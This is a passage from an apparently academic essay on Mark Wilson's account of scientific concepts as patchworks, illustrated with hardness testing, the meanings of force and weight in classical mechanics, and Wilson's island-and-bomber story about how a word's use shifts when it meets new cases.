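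This episode favours the classical picture, because engineers used several tests for what they called "hardness" and were measuring much the same property, even though they could not say what the tests had in common. But Tabor's theory covers only materials that deform permanently under an indenter, and it did not show that scratching, squeezing and abrasion tests measure that property too.

### Where the order reverses

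Scratch and indentation results usually rise together. Nilsen, Dahl and colleagues (2006), in *Abrasivity testing for rock and soils*, reproduce a plot from 1964 that shows the correlation for minerals. Individual pairs can still break the pattern, as these approximate values show (Vickers numbers vary with the load and the crystal face):

| Mineral | Mohs | Vickers |
|---|---|---|
| Calcite | 3 | 150 |
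| Orthoclase | 6 | 700 |
| Pyrite | 6 to 6.5 | 1,500 |
| Quartz | 7 | 1,200 |
| Corundum | 9 | 2,000 |

Quartz scratches pyrite, but a diamond pyramid sinks further into quartz than into pyrite. A likely reason is that cracking matters more in scratching than in indentation. When King and Tabor indented rock salt, which is brittle, it flowed without fracturing, and they attributed this to the high pressure on all sides of the material beneath the indenter. A scratching point confines the material much less.

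Rebound can reverse the order of two metals, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a round-tipped hammer makes a dent of radius a under a constant pressure P in a sample of stiffness E. A shallow dent has a volume proportional to a⁴, so the energy needed to make it is proportional to Pa⁴. The force is proportional to Pa², and the elastic energy that throws the hammer back is proportional to the square of the force divided by Ea, or P²a³/E. If nearly all the energy of the fall goes into the dent, Pa⁴ is the same for every sample. The rebound height is then proportional to P^(5/4)/E, so a metal with a higher P can rebound less if its E is high enough.

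A steel can be harder than an aluminium alloy by an indentation test but softer by a rebound test. Aluminium is about a third as stiff as steel, so if the alloy yields at three-quarters of the steel's indentation pressure, the hammer should bounce about twice as high off the alloy (0.75^(5/4) × 3 ≈ 2.1).

Even a single test can rank two metals in either order, because a Brinell number gives the hardness for only one size of dent, and the ranking can change with the size. Meyer found that the mean pressure under a ball of diameter D is proportional to (d/D)^(n−2), where d is the diameter of the dent and n is 2 for a metal that can't harden any further and more than 2 for one that can. For example, one metal might have a constant pressure of 100 and another a pressure of 200√(d/D), which corresponds to n = 2.5. The second metal is then softer than the first when d/D is 0.16, where its pressure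 is 80, and harder when d/D is 0.36, where its pressure is 120.

Pejaković, Jisa and Franek (2015), in *Abrasion Resistance of Selected Commercially Available Polymer Materials*, ran polymers against quartz sand for up to six hours and found that abrasive wear depended on both the polymer's hardness and how grains embedded themselves in its surface. In an example from Novick and Haueis (2023), *Patchworks and operations*, indentation and abrasion tests yield the same value for a chrome carbide knife but different values for a tool steel knife.

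Official conversion tables are written translation principles. ASTM's E140 standard for metals has separate tables for groups such as non-austenitic steels, nickel alloys and cartridge brass. In the table for non-austenitic steels, Rockwell C 30 corresponds to about 302 Vickers and 286 Brinell, and Rockwell C 60 to about 697 Vickers and 654 Brinell. ASTM calls the conversions approximate and advises engineers to use them only when they cannot run the test that a specification requires. Engineers may not apply the steel table to brass, and no table converts hardness values for steel into values for rubber.

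Tabor's theory explains these limits, because metals differ in how fast they harden and each test strains the metal by a different amount. An encyclopedia entry that Bowman co-wrote calls hardness scales "arbitrarily defined measures" and says that standardized tests compare similar materials. "Arbitrary" fairly describes the choice of ball and load, but not the result for a given steel, because nobody chooses that result.

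### From the brittle side and from the soft side

Hard plastics lie between glass and rubber, so an engineer can judge them by methods learned on either material. Suppose she presses the same ball into two plastics. Plastic A sinks 0.10 mm under the load and keeps a dent 0.06 mm deep. Plastic B sinks 0.15 mm and keeps a dent 0.03 mm deep. If she is used to glass and hardened steel, she will look at the groove or dent that remains and judge that B is harder. If she is used to rubber, she will look at how far the surface sinks under the load and judge that A is harder. Each habit extends a sound method by a small step, but her verdict depends on which materials she learned on first. Brandom describes this path-dependence for samples of intermediate hardness.

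Calibration sometimes removes the conflict. Durometers and the Brinell and Rockwell tests all work on nylon, and *Patchworks and operations* reports that technicians can adjust them to give consistent values there. But this can't work for A and B, because the two tests rank them in opposite orders, and a conversion rule matches higher readings on one scale with higher readings on the other. Whether an overlap between tests produces path-dependence therefore depends on the materials in it.

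### Why Wilson calls hardness a ghost property

Drawing on Wilson's case study, Haueis links the indentation tests for hardness to yield strength, the durometer to Young's modulus, and the sand test to wear rate. Wilson calls hardness a ghost property because these are three properties rather than one. De Benedetto equates the claim that a ghost property has no referent common to all its patches with the claim that each patch has a different referent. Brinell and Vickers tests largely measure the same attribute, so if each test has its own patch, the second claim is false of hardness. The first still holds, and it is all Wilson needs, because a property shared by only some patches cannot determine what the word applies to in all of them.

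People call things hard, and they also say that one thing is harder than another. A defender of the classical picture might say that "hard" stands for something more general, such as resistance to mechanical change, which steel, rubber and quartz all have. This does not account for the comparisons, because general resistance does not determine whether pyrite or quartz has more of it.

The defender could instead count one thing as harder than another only when every suitable test agrees. This gives "harder than" a single meaning and ranks corundum above calcite. But it leaves pyrite and quartz unranked, though a mineralogist can rank them with a scratch test, and it rules out many other comparisons that people make.

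### The case for splitting the word

If "hard" stands for several properties, the obvious remedy is to name each one. Taylor and Vickers (2017), in *Conceptual Fragmentation and the Rise of Eliminativism*, make the general case for such reforms. They say a concept has fragmented when people once assumed that its term had a single meaning, have since found several meanings, none privileged, and use different definitions for different theoretical purposes. They list twenty candidates, including "species", "acid", "memory" and "scientific theory".

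Taylor and Vickers also explain why terms keep acquiring multiple meanings. Somebody defines a term, a critic finds a counterexample, and somebody else offers a new definition to deal with it. No definition covers every case, but several remain useful for the cases that prompted them. Researchers in a growing field also discover phenomena that resemble the old ones without quite matching them, and they stretch the existing vocabulary to fit. Hardness followed only part of this route, since its meanings multiplied more through measuring techniques than through failed definitions, but Taylor and Vickers allow for other routes.

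They worry that people will talk past one another. Two philosophers of physics, Mathias Frisch and Gordon Belot, disagreed about whether classical electrodynamics is consistent. According to Vickers, they meant almost the same thing by "classical electrodynamics", but the small difference made the theory inconsistent as Frisch understood it and consistent as Belot did. An argument about which of two materials is harder could go wrong in the same way.

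Taylor and Vickers think the case for eliminating a fragmented term gets stronger as the term takes on more theoretical roles and as more of an argument depends on it. They do not want to eliminate every such term. Biologists might write "biospecies" or "ecospecies" where the difference matters and keep "species" elsewhere.

Engineers already treat hardness much like this. A specification for a steel blade gives a number and a scale, such as 60 on Rockwell C, because "hard" alone would be too vague. They still talk about hardening a steel or running a hardness test without misleading anyone. This practice addresses most of Taylor and Vickers's concern without new vocabulary, but it works only for people who notice when a scale is missing.

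Haueis defends the shared word with a more detailed account of a patch. He characterizes each patch by the scale at which its users describe things, the technique they use, the domain they apply it to, and the property they pick out. One patch of "hardness", for example, combines large-scale indentation, Brinell or Rockwell testers, metals and yield strength. He argues that researchers can avoid miscommunication and pointless debates without eliminating the word if they keep to his three conditions: reliable techniques, homogeneous domains and significant properties.

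This is a good answer to the objection that several meanings make a word useless, but it is weaker against the charge of equivocation, because the conditions apply within patches and equivocation happens between them. Engineers avoid equivocation by naming the scale and respecting the limits on conversion. Researchers also have to know that they are using a patchwork. Burnston and Haueis, in *Evolving Concepts of "Hierarchy" in Systems Neuroscience*, observe that scientists often recognize only implicitly how such concepts have evolved.

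The two sides are fairly close. Henry Taylor, of Taylor and Vickers, later published a paper called "Attention as a patchwork concept". They still disagree about whether the shared word does anything that its replacements could not. Conix and Chi (2020), in *Against Natural Kind Eliminativism*, argue for keeping the disputed term "natural kind" because it enables fruitful research into what makes a classification non-arbitrary, whatever its failings elsewhere. "Hardness" would be worth keeping on similar grounds if it helped guide people who meet a material that no existing test suits.

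### What joins the patches

The physicist Percy Bridgman faced this kind of problem with pressure. He was producing pressures so high that the existing gauges broke down, and he had to ask whether a new technique measured the same quantity as the old gauges. His answer, operationalism, tied the meaning of a term to the operations that measure it. On the extreme version, every operation defines its own concept. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that this would leave science with an unmanageable number of concepts.

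Hasok Chang, a present-day operationalist, counts a new technique as continuing an old concept if its numbers match the old technique's where both work and if the familiar causal assumptions still hold. Durometers and indenters meet this standard on nylon, but indentation and abrasion tests do not meet it on the tool-steel knife, though engineers regard both as tests of hardness.

Novick and Haueis propose another connection, which they call a general reasoning strategy: a set of steps that people can carry out with different techniques in different domains. For hardness, the steps are to find some measurable form of resistance to mechanical intervention and then assign values to it. For plastics, this led people to measure resistance to squeezing, and "hardness" came to refer to Young's modulus. Brinell-type tests also work on plastics, but manufacturers seldom use them, partly because plastics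 and steels are made in different ways. The strategy narrows the options, and practical needs help determine which one people use.

We can check whether this account has any content against the 1942 manual, which treated magnetic and electrical measurements as hardness tests. The strategy excludes them because neither measures resistance to mechanical intervention, though either could be an indirect sign of it. This seems right. But the strategy also admits too much. Stretching a bar until it breaks measures resistance to mechanical intervention, yet engineers call the result strength, not hardness. Novick and Haueis say that a strategy only makes an extension possible, and that whether it happens depends on history. If so, the strategy explains why "hard" could be extended to plastics, but does not fully explain why the word wasn't extended further.

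A concept may not even have one strategy throughout. Biologists call corresponding parts of organisms homologous, such as a bat's wing and a mole's forelimb. Genes in different species count as homologous because they can be traced to a common ancestor, and the same is true of limbs. On one recent theory, tracing limbs requires identifying the network of genes that gives a body part its identity. A single such network can also produce repeated parts within one animal, such as vertebrae, so biologists call these homologous too, though one vertebra is not descended from another. Tracing ancestry connects genes to limbs, identifying networks connects limbs to vertebrae, and no strategy connects all three.

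De Benedetto (2024), in *Theoretical concepts as goal-derived concepts*, looks instead for unity in the purposes a concept serves. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied categories such as "things to take on vacation", which might include sun cream, skis and a passport. The members share hardly any properties, and an item is a better example the better it serves the goal. De Benedetto suggests that many scientific concepts, including hardness, work like this. This plausibly explains how people can group such different properties under one concept. But a steelmaker checking heat treatment and a mine operator choosing a lining for a chute have different goals, and a goal broad enough to include both would be little help in choosing a test.

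### Telling good patchworks from bad ones

Haueis's conditions do exclude some bad uses. *Hardness and Related Properties* (1972), a paper from an ASTM symposium, covers paint and other thin organic finishes. The measured hardness of a finish depends on its thickness and on the material underneath, so the same paint can give one value on steel and another on wood. A table that ranked paints while ignoring these differences would violate the requirement of a homogeneous domain, though one that compared coats of equal thickness on the same backing could satisfy it.

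The requirement of a significant property is harder to apply. From 1900 to 1948 the Brinell test gave reproducible results on metals, but nobody knew which property it measured. Accepting indirect evidence of significance, such as the steady ratio to tensile strength, is more sensible than requiring researchers to identify the property first, which would make the most successful patch of "hardness" illegitimate for nearly fifty years. Psychologists with rival measures of happiness may be in a similar position. But indirect evidence comes in degrees, so the requirement will not always give a clear answer.

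Scientists have sometimes decided that a patchwork concept had been extended too far. Novick and Haueis study two such clean-ups, which they call conceptual housekeeping. In the late 1960s biologists began to use "sequence homology" for the degree of similarity between two molecules. Critics objected at once that homology meant correspondence between parts, and that corresponding parts can be very dissimilar. Defenders admitted that the usage was deviant but said that overall similarity was the best available evidence of molecular ancestry. The usage lasted for two decades and contributed to the work that identified the archaea as a third domain of life. In 1987 eleven scientists attacked it in the journal *Cell*, and most biologists gave it up.

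The arguments had hardly changed in the meantime, but new technology let biologists read sequences directly and identify corresponding stretches even where they differed. The old techniques were as reliable in 1987 as in 1967, and they still measured the same property of the same molecules. Haueis's conditions can explain the change of verdict only if "significant" means significant compared with whatever else researchers can measure. Novick and Haueis conclude that a concept's structure alone cannot show whether it needs tidying, and that tolerance should be the default.

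The "cortical column" of neuroscience failed for a different reason. In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle lowered electrodes vertically into the part of a cat's brain that responds to touch, and found that neurons near the electrode responded to the same kind of stimulus. He inferred that vertical columns of cells might be the elementary units of the cortex. Other researchers, using different techniques, found various kinds of columns in other areas. Later work showed that many areas have no such organization and that supposed columns often have no clear boundaries between them.

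The individual uses of "column" had little wrong with them, but the claim about the cortex as a whole failed. Haueis's conditions rule that claim out only if we treat it as a further use whose domain is the entire cortex, which is not homogeneous. In his paper on the case, Haueis recommends dropping the concept from the search for a basic unit but keeping it for narrower work, such as studies of brain development.

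## Force and weight in classical mechanics

Engineers never had a theory that covered every test of hardness, so it is not very surprising that "hard" stands for several properties. "Weight" and "force" are a more demanding test of Wilson's account, because both words belong to a theory that physicists have used with great precision for more than three centuries.

### Three answers about one astronaut

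Suppose a woman with a mass of 70 kg travels from the ground to a space station 400 km up. Brandom separates three things people might mean by her weight: her mass, the pull of gravity on her, and the work it takes to move her relative to her surroundings. In rough figures:

| Meaning of "weight" | On the ground | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 70 kg | 70 kg |
| Pull of the Earth's gravity | 687 newtons | 608 newtons |
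| Work to raise her slowly by one metre | 687 joules | about 0 |

An astronaut in an orbiting space station weighs the same as on the ground, about 11% less, or nothing, depending on whether "weight" means her mass, the pull of gravity on her, or the force of the floor supporting her. Gravity still pulls on her, but she floats because the station is falling around the Earth with her, so its floor doesn't push up on her feet. The same thing would happen in a lift whose cable had snapped.

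On the ground nobody has to choose between these meanings. Someone with twice the mass is pulled down twice as hard and takes twice the work to lift, so a shop scale can measure a push and display it in kilograms. In orbit some of the usual inferences fail. A weightless astronaut, for example, can still hurt a colleague she drifts into, because stopping a 70-kilogram person from a speed of 2 metres per second takes the same push as on the ground, 140 newtons for one second.

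Weight is still a fairly easy case. Brandom treats it as a simple atlas, and exact formulas connect the sheets. If m is a person's mass, g the strength of gravity where she is, and a the downward acceleration of the room around her, the pull on her is mg and the work per metre needed to lift her within the room is m(g − a). In an ordinary room a is zero, and in orbit it equals g. A defender of the classical picture could therefore say that "weight" was a slightly careless word and that physicists fixed it by naming its separate meanings. This defence works only if "force" is in better order than "weight", because the formulas rely on the concept of force.

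### Points, rigid bodies and continuous materials

Physicists use "force" in at least three versions of classical mechanics. Wilson (1989), in *John Earman's A Primer on Determinism*, says that "classical physics" does not name a unique thing and that there are "many pretenders to the throne".

The simplest version treats each body as a point that has mass but no size. LibreTexts' *Modeling in Physics* compares this to the dot that stands for a car on a GPS screen, which is all a driver needs to know how far away the next town is. For point masses that attract one another by gravity, the law of motion is:

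mᵢaᵢ = Σ G mᵢmⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) / |xⱼ − xᵢ|³

The sum runs over all the other points, and G is the gravitational constant. A force here is a pull between two points across empty space. This treatment leaves out shape, spin and contact, which works for planets because they are tiny compared with the distances between them. But if two points meet, the distance in the denominator goes to zero and the force becomes infinite. According to Wilson, physicists commonly respond by refusing to count a system with only gravity as a real possibility, even when they can't say what other force would dominate at short range.

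A rigid body has a fixed size and shape. Its centre of mass moves according to F = ma, but it can also rotate. To describe the rotation, physicists need its moment of inertia, which measures how strongly it resists a change in its spin. Coopersmith (2015) notes that the formula for the moment of inertia depends on the body's exact shape. For mass M and radius R, it is ⅖MR² for a solid ball and ⅔MR² for a thin hollow one.

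Treating bodies as rigid also introduces forces that no force law describes. When a bead slides along a wire, the physicist assumes that the wire keeps its shape and then calculates the force needed to keep the bead on it. Examples like this puzzled Wilson as a student. Wilson (2024), in *Katherine Brading and Marius Stan's Philosophical Mechanics in the Age of Reason*, points out that the assumption isn't always true, because a heavy bead sends a pressure wave along the wire. Assuming rigidity sometimes gives no answer. If three gears all mesh with one another, turning one of them seems to require its neighbour to turn both clockwise and anticlockwise. Real gears jam, and an engineer has to consider friction and the stresses inside the parts to work out what happens next.

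Continuum mechanics deals with those stresses by treating matter as if it filled space smoothly. Stress is the force per unit area that the material on one side of an imaginary surface exerts on the material on the other side. Consider a small cube of side h and density ρ. Its mass is ρh³, and the stresses on opposite faces nearly cancel, leaving a net force that is also proportional to h³. Dividing by h³ gives:

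ρa = div σ + b

Here div σ is the net effect of differences in stress from place to place, and b is gravity or any other outside force per unit volume. To use this law, an engineer also needs a constitutive equation for the material, such as Hooke's law, which makes stress proportional to strain. She leaves out the fact that matter consists of atoms.

The three versions of F = ma look like applications of one law because each has mass or density times acceleration on one side and something physicists call force on the other. They are connected, but each step from one to another needs an extra assumption. If you add up F = ma for all the points in a body, the forces between them cancel in pairs, and the total outside force equals the body's mass times the acceleration of its centre of mass. To get the law of rotation, you also have to assume that the force between two points acts along the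 line joining them, or an isolated body could start spinning by itself. In the continuum, both the mass and the total force vanish as h shrinks to zero, so F = ma for a single point of the material reduces to 0 = 0, and the informative law is the one for force per unit volume.

### Two billiard balls

Philosophers since Hume have used colliding billiard balls as their standard example of simple mechanical causation. Wilson thinks the example is not at all simple, and calls point-mass mechanics "a lousy format for investigating billiard ball behavior".

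Suppose a ball moving at 2 metres per second hits an identical ball at rest, head on. If the balls are point masses that interact only on contact, their velocities change in an instant, so the acceleration is infinite and F = ma has no meaning at the moment of collision. Introductory textbooks handle this with the conservation of momentum, which requires the final velocities to add up to 2 metres per second. Wilson objects that they derive this principle from Newton's laws and then rely on it where one of those laws has failed. He classifies conservation of momentum as an extension principle, a rule that physicists add to carry a calculation past a point where the equations fail.

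Wilson mentions a standard repair, which is to restate Newton's second law so that it equates the total change in momentum with the total push over the whole collision, a quantity that stays finite. The restated law is legitimate, but it doesn't predict the outcome. Final speeds of 0 and 2 metres per second satisfy it, and so do speeds of 1 and 1. If the collision also conserves kinetic energy, the moving ball must stop and the other must leave at 2 metres per second, but nothing in the point-mass description explains why real balls lose so little energy.

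Treating the balls as rigid bodies lets a player calculate glancing shots and the effects of spin, and Wilson says that most successful predictions come from this treatment. But it can't explain the rebound, because a perfectly rigid ball can't squash and spring back. Wilson recounts that Newton concluded that perfectly hard atoms would stop when they collided. Engineers therefore measure how much of their relative speed two balls keep after colliding, which is about 95%, and put that number into the calculation.

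To explain the collision, physicists have to let the balls deform. In continuum mechanics the balls flatten where they touch, stress builds up inside them, and they push each other apart as they regain their shape. This replaces the infinite force with a large finite one, but it creates new problems. A sharp corner, such as the edge of a cue, produces infinite stress in a material that obeys Hooke's law, so physicists have to replace that law with one for plastic flow. Shock waves may form, and then calculations that start from different places inside the ball give incompatible stresses at the same point. To continue, physicists borrow further principles from thermodynamics. They also need to know the ball's changing outline to calculate what happens inside it, but the outline depends on what happens inside. Wilson reported in 1989 that no complete and fully rigorous treatment of the collision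 existed.

Most practical calculations leave out the waves and use an adapted version of Hertz's model, which treats the squashed balls as if they were in balance at every moment. This is reasonable for a gentle shot, since the contact lasts about 0.3 milliseconds and a wave crosses the ball in about a tenth of that time, so the stresses can largely even out. Wilson gives the waves a bigger role, saying that the curved back of the ball focuses them and helps to drive the other ball away, which is why people play pool with balls rather than rectangular slugs. The success of Hertz's model suggests that this effect is small in slow collisions.

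Hooke's law describes the material springing back but doesn't explain why it does. Wilson traces this "shape memory" to networks that stay bonded while the ball deforms, and he notes that molecular models often handle it better than continuum mechanics does. But one common way to model molecules is as point masses with forces between them, which is the treatment we started with. Brandom reports that Wilson compares such a sequence to a lousy encyclopedia, in which every article refers the reader to another for details and the last refers her back to the first.

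The circle is less vicious than it sounds. The points at the start stood for whole balls and the points at the end stand for molecules, so no fact is used to explain itself. Only the method and its vocabulary recur. The circle does suggest that the three treatments don't all reduce to one of them. Wilson adds that classical physics can't supply the forces between molecules, because deriving them takes quantum mechanics. Any more basic treatment would therefore lie outside classical mechanics.

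### The "force" of a viscous fluid

Wilson's best evidence that "force" does not always mean a push or pull comes from viscous fluids. When one layer of a fluid slides over another, the faster layer slows down and the slower one speeds up, and physicists attribute this to a viscous force between them. As De Benedetto presents Wilson's account, "force" here refers to the momentum that a small portion of the fluid, called a fluid particle, gains and loses as molecules enter and leave it.

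For example, suppose two boats drift side by side in the same direction, one at 3 metres per second and the other at 1. Every second, each crew tosses a one-kilogram sack straight across to the other boat. The slow boat receives a sack with 3 units of momentum and gives up one with 1 unit, so it gains 2 units per second, and the fast boat loses the same amount. Someone who saw only the boats would report a force of 2 newtons dragging on the fast one and pulling the slow one forward, even though the boats never touch. Part of the apparent effect on each boat is a change in what the boat contains.

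This picture suits gases. In liquids such as water, the molecules are close together, and most of the momentum passes between layers through forces between neighbouring molecules. Physicists use the same equation in both cases, with stress proportional to how quickly the speed changes from layer to layer. So the stress term stands mainly for molecular migration in air and mainly for forces between molecules in water. This complicates Wilson's example but supports his general claim that the form of an equation doesn't reveal what its words refer to. He says something similar about friction and elasticity, where "force" stands for a net effect of the strength of the underlying material and for a measure of internal stress.

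A defender of the classical picture can give a good answer by defining force as the rate at which momentum enters a body. This definition covers gravity, contact, stress and migrating molecules, and it always gives an exact number. "Resistance to mechanical change" is a much weaker general meaning for "hard", because it doesn't determine whether pyrite or quartz is harder. The definition of force also fits Wilson's view that the conservation of momentum holds when laws for particular materials fail.

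By this definition, however, a force can act where nothing pushes or pulls. If a bullet flies at constant speed into a box-shaped region of empty space, the momentum inside the region rises, so the definition implies that a force acts on its contents. To exclude the bullet, we would have to require that a body keep the same matter, but that would also exclude the migrating molecules of a gas. Physicists can keep one meaning for "force" if they give up the inference from a force to something that pushes or pulls. Otherwise, the word refers to different things in different patches, and mechanics is an uneven facade.

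De Benedetto represents Newtonian mechanics by a finite set of particles, with functions for their positions, masses and forces, and a law that each particle's mass times its acceleration equals the sum of the forces on it. Friction is a special case in which one of these forces depends on a power of the particle's velocity. He argues that earlier structuralists could handle viscous fluids in only two ways, both bad. They could treat viscosity as another special case, which hides the change of referent, or put it in a separate theory linked to mechanics, which separates uses that physicists had developed from one another. He instead keeps viscosity within mechanics but holds that neither patch's set of force functions includes the other's.

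The equations don't support De Benedetto's claim that the referent of "force" changes in a viscous fluid. Suppose we divide the fluid into a finite number of portions, so that it fits his framework. The equation for a viscous fluid then sets each portion's mass times its acceleration equal to the sum of the forces on it. Every structure that satisfies this equation therefore also satisfies Newton's law, and the fluid's force functions form a subset of the Newtonian ones. By De Benedetto's own test, the referent has not changed. The change can be found only in the behavior of the molecules, which the equation leaves out.

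### Physics avoidance

Wilson argues that physicists put up with all this because they have no choice. A billiard ball contains roughly 10²⁵ atoms, and even a classical description would need six numbers for each atom, three for position and three for velocity. Treating the ball as rigid reduces the total to twelve. Wilson calls the strategies that make such reductions possible "physics avoidance". Fraser's *Review of Mark Wilson, Physics Avoidance* retells Wilson's story about the Mormon leader Brigham Young, who would tell followers to travel two hundred miles directly south and plant cotton. They obeyed literally and went straight over every hill in the way, whereas a sensible physicist would look for an easier route.

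Liston, in his review of *Physics Avoidance*, explains the idea with a problem that Leonhard Euler solved in the eighteenth century. How much weight can a thin vertical column carry before it buckles? In principle, one could follow the waves that run through the column after someone puts the weight on top, but the calculation is long and unreliable. Euler saw that he could wait, on paper, until friction had used up the energy of the waves. The column is then in balance, and time drops out of the equation:

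EI x″ + Wx = 0

Here x is how far the column has bowed sideways at each height, W is the load, E is the stiffness of the material, and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. If the ends can't move sideways, the column can bow only in the shape of a sine curve that fits its length L. The smallest load that allows this is π²EI/L². For a steel rod one metre long and one centimetre thick, this load is about 970 newtons, roughly the weight of a 99 kg person standing on the ground.

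Leaving out time changes what some of the words mean. In the full description, "the load caused the buckling" means that earlier states of the column led to later ones. In Euler's version, it means that the column would buckle if someone increased the load step by step to the critical value. Liston also points out that the two descriptions contradict each other when combined. The load must wiggle to send a pulse down the column, but Euler's conditions hold the ends still. Engineers can ignore this because the wiggle is over long before the column settles. If the wiggle mattered, they would need a separate model of it and a rule for passing its results to the slower-scale model.

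Euler's method works because the missing variable makes no difference to the question he was asking. This is why Wilson regards facades as achievements, or "triumphs of efficient linguistic engineering", in a phrase Brandom quotes. It is a mistake to treat a facade as one complete theory and draw conclusions from its gaps. John Norton's dome may be an example of this mistake. Norton imagined a point mass at rest on top of a dome shaped so that F = ma becomes r″ = √r in suitable units, where r is the distance from the top. The mass can stay there forever, but the equation also allows it to sit still until any moment T and then slide off by itself, with r = (t − T)⁴/144 from then on. Norton concluded that classical mechanics is not deterministic.

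*Wilson on the Missing Physics* (2009), an online discussion of Wilson's reply, reports his view that Norton relied on one fragment of classical mechanics and misread its "descriptive holes". Norton's dome combines a point with no size and a surface that never bends, and no real object is like either. Norton could answer that he was asking about the theory, not real domes. That answer is fair if there is a single theory to ask about, but Wilson denies this.

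### Objections to the history

Wilson's interest in mechanics is partly historical. He traces the dispute between classical and anti-classical views of concepts, and with it the birth of analytic philosophy, to nineteenth-century debates about the foundations of mechanics. De Benedetto refers readers to a 2010 critical survey of this history by the philosopher Michael Friedman.

Milkov also disputes Wilson's history. Wilson admires applied mathematicians and engineers such as Oliver Heaviside and Franz Reuleaux, who saw that the concepts of mechanics change meaning from one setting to another. Milkov replies that Russell was working on pure mathematics, where Frege, Dedekind and Peano gave him more powerful tools. Milkov asks whether Wilson's engineers could have helped anyone reach a theory with the deductive power of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Russell and Whitehead tried to derive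 mathematics from logic.

Wilson can concede this without changing his account of fluids or billiard balls. The history matters more when he uses it to suggest that attempts to bring a science under general axioms tend to fail. Fraser gives a counterexample from electromagnetism. After Maxwell, physicists used Lagrange's formulation of mechanics as an abstract framework, which helped them introduce the concept of the electromagnetic field. She also finds Wilson more generous to axioms than his polemics suggest, since he credits them with giving scientists more freedom to form new concepts. The failure to unify "force" is therefore evidence only about that word, and other words need their own case studies.

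### Is there one way the world is?

Brandom raises a deeper difficulty about Wilson's realism. Wilson holds throughout that words adapt to a world that is the way it is whatever anyone says about it. But if people can grasp properties only by using predicates that behave like "force", Brandom asks what they mean when they speak of the one way the world objectively is. He also wonders why Wilson expects to find a firm foundation in quantum mechanics, when some of the best-understood classical physics goes round in a circle.

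Wilson calls himself a "stout scientific realist", and Fraser thinks this is compatible with much of what he says. A word can refer to different things in different patches, and all of them can exist independently of us. Wilson doubts how far a given piece of mathematics applies, not whether it represents anything where it does apply. But Fraser sees a tension between this realism and some of his examples. Models of the same material may describe it as continuous at one scale and as separate particles at another. Engineers used to calculate the stresses in an aircraft wing by dividing it into squares and ignoring the corners. The method worked, although a wing really made of such squares would have infinite stress at every corner, so a successful calculation is weak evidence that the description it relies on is true.

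Wilson could reply by separating two claims that Brandom's phrase might cover. One is that something independent of us determines which methods work and where they fail. The other is that a single vocabulary could describe all of it. The billiard balls and the viscous fluids count against the second claim, at least within classical mechanics, but they give no reason to doubt the first. For example, three mutually meshed gears jam whatever theory the engineer holds.

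This doesn't remove the difficulty altogether. To say that "force" changes its referent in a gas, Wilson needs a description that distinguishes molecules migrating from molecules pushing each other. He gets it from molecular physics, which has gaps of its own. But the description only has to be accurate enough to tell the two processes apart, and the evidence for that doesn't depend on whether physics has a last level. Whether a comparable description underlies value concepts is a separate question.

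Wilson himself gives some support to Brandom's doubt about quantum mechanics. In 1989 he noted that physicists first treat the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, as a skeleton, and then have to search for a mathematical setting in which it has a definite meaning. So quantum mechanics needs some of the same repairs as the theory of billiard balls. But a theory can need such repairs without its words changing their referents, and it would take case studies like the one on viscous fluids to show that the referents change in quantum mechanics.

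## How use shifts when a word meets new cases

People extended "hard" from metals to plastics, and "force" from planets to viscous fluids, without setting out to change either word's meaning. Wilson described how this can happen long before he wrote about facades. His example, in *Predicate meets property* (1982), is an isolated community that encounters an aeroplane for the first time.

### The bomber on the island

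Collins (2011) retells the story in *Why the Debate Between Originalists and Evolutionists Rests on a Semantic Mistake*, an essay on how to read old laws. The people of a remote island apply their word "bird" to terns, ibises and the other birds they know. When a B-52 bomber lands, they say a silver bird has fallen from the sky. They examine it and find that it isn't alive and people built it, but they go on calling it a bird. When they need to distinguish terns and ibises from planes, they call them "feathered birds".

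If the bomber had instead crashed in the jungle unseen, the islanders who found it would have called it a great silver house. After learning that such things can fly, they would have distinguished flying houses from earthbound ones, and they would never have called a plane a bird.

*We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Jackman 1999) leaves out the houses, which makes it easier to see why the order matters. Jackman's islander, Edwin, believes that everything that flies is a bird and that every bird is alive. Both beliefs are true of everything on the island, but a plane flies and isn't alive, so once he encounters one he has to give up one of the beliefs. If he first sees a plane overhead, he calls it a bird, and when it lands he concludes that some birds aren't alive. If he first sees a plane on the ground, he says that it isn't a bird, and when it takes off he concludes that some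 flying things aren't birds. Either way, he thinks he is using the word as he always has.

### What the story is meant to prove

Did "bird" apply to planes before the islanders had met one? The argument that the word's meaning had not decided this has five steps:

1. Until the bomber arrives, the two histories are identical. The islanders have the same birds, the same beliefs and the same past uses of the word. They also have the same dispositions: in both histories, they would call a plane a bird if they first saw it flying and a house if they first found it on the ground.
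2. Whatever determined the word's extension at that time was part of this shared situation.
3. So the word had the same extension in both histories.
4. Once the islanders in each history know all the relevant facts about the bomber, neither group has a better claim than the other to be following the established use of "bird".
5. If the earlier extension had included planes, the group that calls them birds would have the better claim. If it had excluded planes, the other group would. So it did neither.

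A critic could reject step 4 by saying that one group made a mistake. Someone who has seen a whale only from a boat may call it a fish, but this doesn't show that "fish" left the case open. But people usually correct such mistakes when they learn more, and the islanders keep their classification after learning what the bomber is. The critic therefore needs another reason to side with one group. The best candidate is the biology that terns and ibises share, the kind of fact Kripke and Putnam appeal to.

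The philosopher Gary Ebbs rejects step 2. On his view, as Collins reports it, how people use a word and what the world is like do not determine the word's extension. "Bird" could then have had a different extension in each history even if nothing else differed. Collins objects that something ought to make it true that a word has the extension it has. This seems right, because otherwise we could not explain why "bird" had one extension and not the other.

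The story is also rather artificial. Collins has to set aside insects and spears and stipulate that the island has no flightless birds. Most real communities have seen bees, bats and thrown stones, and settled long ago that flying is not enough to make something a bird. So the argument shows that a word's past use can fail to decide a new case, not that this usually happens.

Physicists faced such a choice in 1933, when Carl Anderson announced the discovery of the positron in a paper called "The Positive Electron". If that name had caught on, textbooks would now say that electrons come with either charge. Collins thinks "positron" caught on instead largely because it was easier to say.

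### Several standards with no fixed order

On the island, flight, feathers, life and hatching from eggs always go together, so nobody has to decide how much each counts toward being a bird until the first plane, a bomber, arrives. By the time the islanders examine it, they have already called it a bird many times. They can keep those statements only by giving up the belief that birds are alive. Jackman calls this entrenchment. If they had found the bomber on the ground, the statements that it was not a bird would have become entrenched instead.

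One such decision can change later ones. Suppose an ostrich turns up a year after the bomber. It has feathers and hatched from an egg, but it can't fly. Before the bomber, the islanders would probably have called it a bird with an odd defect. Now that they use "bird" for whatever flies, they may well say it isn't one.

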